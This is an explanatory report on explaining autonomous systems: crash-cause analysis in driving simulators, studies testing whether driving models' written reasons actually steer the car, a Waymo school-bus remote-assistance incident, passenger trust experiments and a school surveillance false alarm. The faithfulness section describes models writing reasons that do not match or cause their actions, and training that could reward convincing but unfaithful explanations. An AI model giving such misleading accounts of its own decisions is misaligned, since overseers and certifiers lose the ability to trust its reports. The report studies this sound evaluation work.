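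The definitions also assume that the same scene always produces the same result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that some simulators give different outcomes when engineers repeat a test. Suppose a crash occurs in 90% of identical runs. Removing an irrelevant obstacle would then seem to prevent the crash one time in ten, which would produce about five false leads in a sample of 50. Engineers could repeat each run and compare crash rates, but that would multiply the number of runs needed.

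### Obstacles that react to one another

The method treats obstacles as independent, so an engineer can remove one and leave the others where they are. This is reasonable for cones on a track but often wrong for traffic. Suppose a car hits a cyclist who has swung out to pass a parked van. If the engineer deletes the van, the cyclist remains in the middle of the lane, and the car may still crash. If it does, the result will be that removing the van made no difference, even though the cyclist would not have been there without it.

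Elimelech and colleagues keep the shape of the track fixed, so their explanations can never mention a tight bend, even if it contributed to every crash. The explanations also list the obstacles that mattered but not what the network did wrong, such as misjudging a gap or turning too late. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a tool that also uses simulated counterfactuals but traces a driving violation to a software component and the message it sent. The tool identified the correct component and message in every case in a benchmark of real bugs. Engineers can apply it to software whose components exchange messages, but an end-to-end network has no such messages. Some driving networks produce written reasons for their actions, but engineers would have to check those against the car's behaviour too.

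### A changed outcome can be another crash

Removing the obstacles in a necessary explanation must change the outcome, and crashing into a different obstacle counts as a change. For example, obstacles 1 and 3 would still form a necessary explanation if removing them made the car hit obstacle 8 instead of obstacle 6. Elimelech and colleagues show a scene in which removing one obstacle makes the car crash in a different place.

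Separating types of crash makes sense when an investigator wants to explain why the car hit obstacle 6, because the explanation needs obstacles that reproduce that crash, not just any crash. This separation is less suitable for preventing harm, because it treats a different crash the same as a safe drive.

It also affects the comparison with DeCaF. Yaacov and colleagues describe the task as finding a similar scene in which the car passes, but define a valid result as one that avoids the original failure. A scene with a different crash would meet that definition, so the success rates may overstate how often the car drove safely. An engineer could require a status of 1, meaning the car finishes the course, but the search might then need more runs and produce larger sets. A team that cites a necessary explanation in a safety case should at least report whether the car finished.

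### Causes inferred from recorded data

Investigators can also look for causes in recorded data without simulating the crash, for example by learning general patterns from many runs. Marfil and colleagues list one such method, which explains robot failures with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. According to *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), methods that learn causes from observation need plenty of data, good examples of the causal relationships, and relationships that stay the same over time. Recorded data may meet none of these requirements, because crashes are rare for a well-trained controller and retraining can change how it reacts.

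*Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) applies a causal model to the record of a single failure. The method infers from the record which random disturbances were present, changes one possible cause in the model and calculates whether the failure would still have occurred. It considers only one cause at a time to keep the calculation manageable. In the scene with obstacles 1 and 3, a search with that restriction would identify neither obstacle as a cause, because removing either one alone leaves the crash unchanged.

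## Do the reasons a driving model writes match what the car does?

Some neural networks that drive cars also write a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". If investigators could rely on that reason, they would not need hundreds of simulated runs to find out that the truck affected the manoeuvre. But the network outputs both the reason and the car's path, and the reason may have had no effect on the path.

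### From camera images to a sentence and a path

These networks are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in images and text and produce movements. Attempts to explain driving in words predate them. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) mentions BDD-X, a small 2018 dataset of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour, and later projects such as DriveGPT4 that automated some of the writing.

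Alpamayo is a family of open driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The first, Alpamayo-R1, is now called Alpamayo 1. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026 and Alpamayo 2 Super in August. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the models' written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". The models run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

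NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes how Alpamayo 1.5 gets from images to a path:

1. Four cameras each supply four frames from the last 0.4 seconds, and motion sensors supply the car's 16 most recent positions. A user can add text, such as a navigation instruction.
2. A vision-language model writes a short reason that links a driving decision to its cause.
3. A second network, the action expert, uses the first network's internal representation to choose accelerations and curvatures for the next 6.4 seconds.
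4. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart.

The reason comes before the path, which makes it look like the cause. Write *s* for the scene (the images and the car's recent motion), *r* for the reason and *τ* for the path. The model's outputs then have the probability

*P*(*r*, *τ* | *s*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*τ* | *r*, *s*)

The last term contains *s* as well as *r*, so the action expert can use everything the reason describes without using the reason itself. When a truck blocks the left of the lane, the images could lead one part of the network to write "nudge right" and another part to steer right, with no link between the two. The sentence and the path would still match, and would probably do so in most ordinary traffic.

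The training data doesn't show whether the reasons match the car's behavior either. Annotators found the moment of a decision in a recorded drive, chose the decision from a fixed list and named causes that were visible before that moment. This prevents vague text such as "be cautious", but the reasons are still an observer's account of somebody else's driving. NVIDIA also offers Alpamayo 2 Super as an automatic annotator, which by default has access to the path the car went on to take. A model trained on such data learns to write reasons that an observer would find plausible.

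Writing reasons seems to improve a model's driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance in this way, whether or not it is faithful. A model could drive better because it learned to write reasons in training, and still not use those reasons to steer.

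### Training a model without reasons or cameras

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained the same model with and without reasons. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, and used GPT-4.1 to write the reasons. They gave GPT-4.1 the path the driver had taken and told it to write as though it were predicting that path. Each example also contained a text summary of the car's current motion, past positions and route.

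The table shows results over three seconds of driving. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the recorded one. In the closed-loop test, a simulated car follows its own plan while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion summary, reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion summary | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
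| Motion summary only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasons | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

A driving model with neither camera images nor written reasons planned as well as one with both. Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that the written reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan. They also mirrored the car's past positions, so that a car drifting left appeared to have drifted right. The planned path switched sides, but in every output they inspected from one model, the written reason still correctly supported the original direction.

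The blind model's score may be better evidence about the benchmark than about reasoning. Over three seconds, a car usually keeps moving as it was, so its recent motion is often enough to predict its path. A model's driving can be unaffected by its written reasons in such a test and still depend on them when a child runs into the road.

Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This is closer to a direct test of the reason's effect, but two different paths can earn similar scores, so measuring how far the path moved would be better.

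### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made that measurement on four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited text and the original images. They made five kinds of edit:

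- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with the same amount of meaningless text.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene, such as accelerating instead of slowing for speed bumps.
- **Negate:** use a template to reverse the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear.
- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

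A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of edit = distance moved after the edit − distance moved after the paraphrase

The distance is the average gap between matching points on the old and new paths. If an edit moved a path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.2, the effect would be 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked each model's camera input. The table gives average effects in metres. ORION's results come from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset, and the other models' results come from 349 events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

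| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Swap | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Negate | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Mistake | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its meaning had little effect on them. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on DriveLM. ORION's planner receives an internal signal from the language model rather than the written text, which may be why a wrong decision in the text changed its path no more than a paraphrase did.

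Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its written reason. All three edits that changed the decision moved its path by about half a metre or more, and the largest effect was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But deleting the reason moved the path hardly any further than rewording it. The images and the reason may each be enough to produce the same path, in which case a deletion test would miss the reason's influence.

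Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. The figure of 19.46% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it compares the effect of editing the reasoning with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change. Even in a model that obeyed the text completely, changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right might move the path by only a metre or so. The figure also averages over the whole path, and at the endpoint the same edit moved the car by 2.09 metres, about 23% of the 9.26 metres for blanked cameras. If that shift were sideways, it could put a car partly into the next lane.

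It is also unclear how a safe model should respond to a false reason. If an engineer inserts "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, a car that brakes anyway is driving well. But the test would also show that the braking did not depend on the written reason, so a safety case could not cite the model's own written reason as the cause of the braking.

### Removing the object that the reason names

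Manalu and colleagues also changed the images without changing the text. They erased from the camera frames an object that a model had named in its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

The new reasons no longer cited the erased objects, but the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

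The change in the text is mildly encouraging, because it shows that the reasons depend on the images. But it doesn't show that the cited objects affect the driving, since a passenger describing the road would also stop mentioning a truck that had gone. A certifier would learn more from how much each path changed when the cited object was erased, and whether it changed less when an unmentioned object was erased.

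### Left, right and the curve of the road

In the simplest test, which requires no edits, Manalu and colleagues selected scenes where a model's reason committed it to moving left or right, then checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
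| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The endpoint of a path is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre, so the Alpamayo results may not be as bad as they look beside the roughly 50% that tossing a coin would score. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset and a nudge out of the lane as a brief crossing followed by a return. A car could pass the truck exactly as the model had written and be back in the middle of its lane when the path ends.

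Bends cause a larger problem. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that travels a distance *d* while keeping to its lane ends up about *d*² / (2*R*) to one side of its original heading. At 36 km/h it covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 300 metres carries it about 6.8 metres to the left. If it also moved half a metre to the right to avoid the truck, the test would count the path as contradicting the reason. Foutter and colleagues tell their automatic annotator that sideways offset alone is not evidence of a manoeuvre on a curving road.

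Another result is more informative because left and right bends should roughly cancel over many scenes. The median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart. This suggests that the car was rarely still displaced at the end of the path after a stated manoeuvre, but it doesn't show whether the car had moved over and come back or had never moved over. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane as it passed the obstacle would show which happened.

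AutoVLA's high scores need equally careful interpretation. Its median left and right endpoints on DriveLM were 7.06 metres apart, which is more like turning than nudging, and turns are easy to detect from an endpoint. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could make both its reason and its path point left without either affecting the other. In the editing test, rewriting AutoVLA's decision moved its path by only 0.26 metres on average, which is consistent with this explanation. AutoVLA's reasons seem to match its driving well but have only a weak effect on it.

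### Five checks on one explanation

Foutter and colleagues began with a small human evaluation of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models. NVIDIA first trains these models to imitate recorded drives and written reasons, then improves them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. One annotator compared the reasons from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and the researchers recorded which version planned the more accurate path. Paths often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse. Because the evaluation relied on a single annotator and split the samples into six categories, it could show only that better driving does not reliably come with better reasons.

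They then built a planner that writes its explanation in stages: a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "yield" and "lane keeping". Five checks compare the parts:

1. Does the description fit the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path do what the justification claims?

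The fifth check catches cases where the model's written reasons support braking hard and its stated decision is "yield", but the car barely slows down. An explanation is consistent only if it passes all five checks.

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their strict definition of a faithful model requires each stage to depend only on the stage before it. With *e* for the description, *j* for the justification and *m* for the decision, this gives

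*P*(*e*, *j*, *m*, *τ* | *s*) = *P*(*e* | *s*) × *P*(*j* | *e*) × *P*(*m* | *j*) × *P*(*τ* | *m*)

Here the path *τ* no longer depends directly on the scene *s*, only on the text. If somebody replaced "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the images showed.

The argument that a faithful model must pass the checks is that each of its stages comes from the one before, so a perfect judge would find each neighbouring pair consistent. The justification and the path are linked only through the decision, so they must be consistent too. An explanation that fails a check therefore cannot have come from a faithful model.

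This proof assumes that each stage follows from the last in meaning as well as in cause, which may not be true. The car that brakes for a life-size advert and writes "pedestrian ahead" would fail the first check, even though its explanation is faithful in the usual sense. When a check fails, engineers know that something is wrong but still have to find out what.

The argument against sufficiency is easier to accept, because a network can compute its path directly from the images and separately write an explanation that matches it. The car that brakes for the painted stripes of a crossing while a person is walking across could describe the person, justify yielding, decide to yield and slow down. It would pass all five checks even though its explanation left out the stripes that made it brake.

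The strict definition is also too demanding for a real car. The words "turn right" do not give the position of the kerb, so a model has to use the images again to steer safely. A safety case only needs to show that the choice of manoeuvre depends on the stated reason, even if the details of the path do not.

### Pinocchio and what it rewards

Running the five checks by hand on every training example would take too long, so Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to do it. They collected 40,000 explanations, some with deliberate contradictions, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each one as consistent or inconsistent on each check. In a trial on 100 explanations, Gemini's labels matched the majority vote of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. They then trained Pinocchio on Gemini's labels, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on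 new examples.

The researchers used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward while training a planner. They compared this planner with two others. One was rewarded only for an accurate path, and the other was also rewarded when another AI model judged that its reasoning agreed with the expert reasoning. They trained the planners on driving scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

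| | Path reward only | Agreement with expert reasoning | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits image | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification follows | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Decision follows | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out decision | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits justification | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

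Foutter and colleagues summarise the gains as 4% and 18%, but these are percentage-point increases, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the results, which may have raised the planner's score. Even so, nearly four in ten explanations failed at least one check.

Pinocchio gives the planner the same reward whether it learns to follow its stated reasons or only learns to write reasons that fit its path. In the second case, the explanations would become more convincing but no more faithful, and the remaining faults would be harder to notice. Researchers could tell which had happened by running Manalu and colleagues' editing test on the planner before and after training with Pinocchio.

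Tests on unfamiliar scenes provide some evidence of a real link between a model's written reasons and the car's actions. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The Pinocchio-trained planner recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded suitably in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This is a difference of about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. When a cyclist was added to the road, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. The planner rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but sped up.

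### What NVIDIA has done about consistency

NVIDIA made agreement between reason and path a training goal from the start. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved "reasoning-action consistency" by 37%. The page for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats that number beside a leftover editing note to update it "when have 10B model", so the figure seems to predate the model that people can download. The figure also measures agreement, and AutoVLA's results show that a reason can agree with the path while having little control over it. Song and colleagues similarly object that the Alpamayo-R1 work did not use interventions to test whether planning depended on understanding the scene.

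NVIDIA reports separate scores for the accuracy of Alpamayo 2 Super's paths and the quality of its reasoning. A model could score well on both even if its reasons had no effect on its paths. NVIDIA also suggests using the reasons to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, but that diagnosis could be wrong if the path doesn't depend on the reasons. For example, a car might clip a stopped truck after the model correctly wrote that it would nudge right. An engineer might conclude that the action expert, which generates the path, failed to follow sound reasoning, when it had not used the reasoning and had misinterpreted the images.

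Foutter and colleagues' paper is the closest to a developer's answer to doubts about whether the written reasons affect the car's path, since co-author Marco Pavone directs autonomous vehicle research at NVIDIA. They accept that agreement between reason and action is too weak a standard, and list a closed-loop test of their planner as a next step.

### What a certifier could require

NVIDIA says the reasons support the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, the source of the stop-sign example. Before accepting them as evidence, a certifier could ask which model wrote them. A small model in a car may have learned to copy a large model's paths more closely than the large model's reasons, or the reverse, so test results for Alpamayo 2 Super do not apply to it. The developer would have to test the version that will drive the car, and retest it after retraining.

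The certifier could then ask for Manalu and colleagues' editing test on the manoeuvres that the safety case relies on. If those include braking, the developer should edit the model's reasons for braking and report the change in speed and stopping distance, with paraphrases as a control. It would be fair to compare that change with the normal difference between the model's paths when it stops and when it drives on. The developer should set the pass mark before running the test.

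Image tests should erase both objects that the model's reason names and objects that it doesn't. Erasing a pedestrian named in the reason should change the path, while erasing an unnamed parked car usually should not. If erasing either of two objects alone doesn't change the path, the developer should erase both together. To detect a car that brakes for painted stripes, the test would also have to erase features that no reason ever mentions.

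Counting contradictions between a model's reasons and the car's paths would require a measure that allows for bends and for nudges that end early. A certifier who wanted 95% confidence that the contradiction rate was under 1% would need about 300 independent scenes without a single contradiction, for each type of manoeuvre. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no contradictions in 300 scenes would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or just under 5%. People, or an AI model that took no part in the training, should judge a sample of the scenes.

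If a model failed these tests, engineers could still search its test drives for contradictions, such as a car that writes "yield" but does not slow down. But they could not use the drives without contradictions as evidence that the car had acted for the reasons it gave.

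## What do operators do with explanations while a system is running?

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question about the bus to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove on. Remote assistants give information or advice to a driverless vehicle that still does its own driving. They have to act on whatever is on their screen at that moment, whereas a certifier can spend weeks testing a system's explanations before release.

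### A question about a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the event. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was picking up children at about 7:55 a.m. on an undivided five-lane road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car had nobody in it and was coming the other way. It stopped, as Texas law required, and was the first vehicle to do so.

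Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. No crash occurred. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the event, and that the event came a month after Waymo announced a software recall that regulators later questioned.

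From the question, the agent could work out part of the car's state. Its software had found something that might be a school bus with its signals on, and could not settle the matter alone. Much of what a fuller explanation would contain was missing from the wording:

| Content | What the question conveyed |
|---|---|
| What the car had perceived | Possibly a school bus with active signals |
| How certain the software was | Not certain, but no figure and no reason |
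| Which signals it had detected | Nothing about the lights or the stop arms |
| The rule that applied | Only a hint that active signals matter |
| What the car would do after each answer | Nothing |
| Request | Answer the question |

The most serious omission from the question may be what the car will do next. An agent could read the question as a request to label a picture, and might take more care if it included "If you answer No, this car will drive past the bus."

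The question also combines two conditions, so "No" is correct both if the vehicle is not a school bus and if it is a school bus with its signals off. If "Yes" and "No" were the only answers available, an agent who couldn't see the signals clearly had to guess.

These are inferences from eight words. The agent may also have had live video, a map or training that supplied the rest. The NTSB's account does not describe the agent's screen or workload, the delay on any video, or the reason for the answer. The most useful change would depend on that reason:

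| If the agent answered "No" because… | This might have helped |
|---|---|
| the lights looked dark in the picture | A clip lasting several seconds, since a still can catch a flashing light when it is off |
| the stop arms were too small to see | An enlarged view of the side of the bus |
| the question was ambiguous | Separate questions about the vehicle, the lights and the arms, each with "can't tell" as an answer |
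| the agent didn't know the car would then move | A statement of what the car would do next |
| other cars were passing, so the bus seemed not to be loading | A message that the software had detected a stop arm, if it had |
| the agent pressed the wrong button | A second confirmation before the car passes any school bus |

Waymo could also make the car rely less on a single answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. The odds that the signals are on, after a "No", are:

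odds after = odds before × *P*("No" | signals on) / *P*("No" | signals off) = 4 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.08

That still leaves about a 7.5% chance that children are boarding, which is far too high for the car to proceed. A second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would reduce it to about 0.2%. The NTSB has not reported how certain Waymo's software was or how it weighs an agent's answer.

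Staying put until someone is sure can also cause problems. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a blackout in San Francisco during which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Waiting behind a school bus is less of a problem, because the bus will leave within a minute or two and the law requires the wait anyway. Designers could therefore require much stronger evidence before letting a car pass a bus than before letting it pass a parked van.

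Outsiders can't tell how often agents make such mistakes. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies about their remote assistance, and School Bus Fleet reports that all of them refused to disclose how often their staff step in. The total number of school-bus questions is unknown, so the wrong answer in Austin could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Markey also found that the delay between vehicle and agent varied widely, and that each company set its own threshold for a dangerous delay. Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, though the agent in the Austin case was in the United States.

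### Trust is easier to measure than caught errors

The agent who answered the Waymo car could help only by being right when the car was unsure. Many experiments on explanations instead measure things like how safe people feel or how much they trust the machine. These feelings and people's accuracy can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example. A supervisor reviews 100 actions that a system proposes, 10 of them wrong, first without explanations and then with convincing ones.

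| | No explanations | Convincing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right actions stopped needlessly | 9 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Correct decisions in total | 86 | 91 |
| Agreement with the system | 86 | 95 |

The supervisor agrees with the system more often and makes more correct decisions, so a study of trust or overall accuracy would report a success. But the supervisor also lets through seven wrong actions instead of five. If the wrong actions are the dangerous ones, the explanations have made the system less safe. The same problem can arise when clinicians rely on explanations from a diagnostic system.

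Explanations may raise trust even when they contain no information. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. They similarly predicted that passengers in their own experiment would feel safer with vague explanations that hid a car's mistakes.

### Thirty-nine passengers in a simulator

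Participants in that experiment, at the University of Oxford, sat in a driving simulator and wore a virtual-reality headset. Most had a driving licence, but only two had ever been in a self-driving car. Each took three rides of about four minutes, in an order that varied between participants. The simulated car announced what was ahead and gave reasons for its actions, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."

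In one ride, the car gave vague explanations, in which every moving thing except a pedestrian was a "vehicle" and a traffic light was a "traffic sign" with no colour given. In the other two, the explanations were specific, and the researchers put mistakes into them, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or a green light "switched off". The mistakes never affected the driving, which was safe and legal throughout.

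| | Vague | Specific, few mistakes | Specific, many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a mistake | Hidden by the wording | 1 of 22 | 12 of 24 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Average button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel when an explanation or a decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Anxiety and button presses were significantly higher in the ride with many mistakes than in either of the others. The prediction about vague explanations failed. Feelings of safety in the ride with vague explanations did not differ significantly from those in either of the other rides, and the difference between 4.89 and 4.93 is negligible, although the paper's abstract reports that vague explanations lowered feelings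 of safety.

The participants' wish to take over was significantly stronger with many mistakes than with vague explanations, but not significantly stronger than with few mistakes. They had no way to actually take over.

A car that misidentifies half of what it announces deserves less trust, so the drop in felt safety doesn't mean the explanations failed. A passenger who could take control would be right to prepare to do so, but the same information mostly worries a passenger who can't. This is a reason for the company to give a remote supervisor specific explanations, even if it gives vaguer ones to passengers in the back seat.

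The experiment provides little evidence about catching driving errors, because the car made none. Participants pressed the button 4.9 times on average, so even if each press answered a different spoken mistake, the average participant reacted to at most roughly 41% of the twelve. But nobody had asked them to look for mistakes, and some may have noticed that a "cyclist" was on foot without feeling anxious about it.

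Eye tracking hints that passengers watched the road more closely when they could hear that the car was often wrong. Omeiza and colleagues measured how far participants' gaze was from that of one of the researchers, who took the same rides while watching the lane ahead and the objects the car named. The average distance was 7.66 with few mistakes and 3.20 with many, a significant difference. One passenger said they had wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to check that the car was making the right decisions. However, the comparison depends on a single researcher's gaze, and each kind of explanation had its own route through the simulated town, so the scenery could account for part of the difference.

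Earlier work that Omeiza and colleagues cite measured how well drivers took over from an automated system. The drivers had to watch both the road and the instruments, and researchers added a display at the edge of their vision that showed how uncertain the system was. The display reduced the drivers' workload and improved their performance when they took control, although it gave no reasons for the uncertainty. When a person has seconds to respond, knowing that the system is uncertain may be more useful than knowing why.

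### Explaining a distant boat to its operator

Operators of underwater vehicles usually have more time than drivers, but the vehicles have little bandwidth for sending updates. If a vehicle does something valid but unexpected, such as leaving its planned route to go round an obstacle, its operator may misunderstand and abort the mission. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues worked with SeeByte, which makes control software for underwater and surface vehicles, to build an explainer for this problem.

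The explainer does not read the control software's reasons. It works from five facts that the vehicle publishes, including its current objective, its type of progress and whether it has found an obstacle:

1. A decision tree uses the five facts to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out, such as transit, survey or obstacle avoidance.
2. A second method scores how much each fact contributed to the prediction.
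3. A program puts the behaviour and its apparent cause into a sentence for the operator.

The operator can ask why the vehicle did something, why it changed its plan, or what it would do if one of the facts were different. The tree is separate from the control software, so SeeByte can add an explainer without changing that software. However, the tree is only a proxy, like the random forest used to explain London driving in Omeiza's thesis.

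Gavriilidis and colleagues trained the tree on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions, and it identified the right behaviour about 90% of the time. In a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, it was right for 99% of 1,331 records. The river trial was easier in one respect because the vehicles never had to hold position, a behaviour the tree had sometimes confused with others in simulation.

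The remaining errors seem to have occurred when the vehicle was changing tasks. In the river trial, the tree's only errors were confusing transit with survey, and the researchers suspect that the published facts did not fully capture the change from one to the other. In one simulated mission, the survey had already begun, but a misleading fact about progress led the explainer to produce a false explanation. Operators are probably most likely to ask "why?" just when a vehicle changes what it is doing, so an error rate of 1% over all records could be much higher over the records they ask about.

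For the same false prediction, the tree used three facts, but the scoring method attributed the result to the current objective alone. An operator who read the scores would not have learned that the tree had also used the progress fact, which was the one to check.

The accuracy figures measure only the tree's performance. Gavriilidis and colleagues evaluated the system with people only informally and left a formal evaluation to future work, so it is still unknown whether the sentences would have prevented a needless abort or helped anyone notice a real fault.

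Studies of robot failures address that question somewhat more directly. The experiment in which a Baxter robot failed to hand over a cup showed what people want explained after a failure, and the tests of HEXAR showed whether its explanations named the true cause. Neither result shows that a person would then do the right thing. Gavriilidis and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, who generated explanations of a robot's faults to help people assist in its recovery. A study with that aim can count how many people find the fault and choose a remedy that works. For a supervisor's safety case, it should also count how many accept a wrong explanation and make things worse.

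### An alert at Kenwood High School

Many times a day, surveillance software flags something in a camera image and a person, like the Waymo agent, has to decide whether it is real. On 20 October 2025, one such alert at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, ended with police pointing guns at students who had been eating crisps.

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a system that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. It raised an alert when a 16-year-old was outside the school with a bag of Doritos after football practice. The school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times, and the news outlet The Banner describes what Omnilert's staff did first.

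| Time (p.m.) | Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7:04 | Omnilert's reviewers | The flagged image | Judged that it resembled a gun, and sent the image, a short video and the camera's location to the schools |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police safety facilitator | The alert | Found no weapon and cancelled the alert |
| By 7:17 | The principal | A text message with a link to the video | Enlarged the image, missed the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer |
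| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | Police officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the student |

Reviewers correctly rejected the alert within about two minutes, but officers still arrived 17 minutes after it was cancelled. The message became more certain at each step after the principal, until a possible gun that software had flagged and reviewers had rejected was reported as a person with a weapon.

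The Banner reports the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the video on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand. The investigators found that zooming in could cause a user to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

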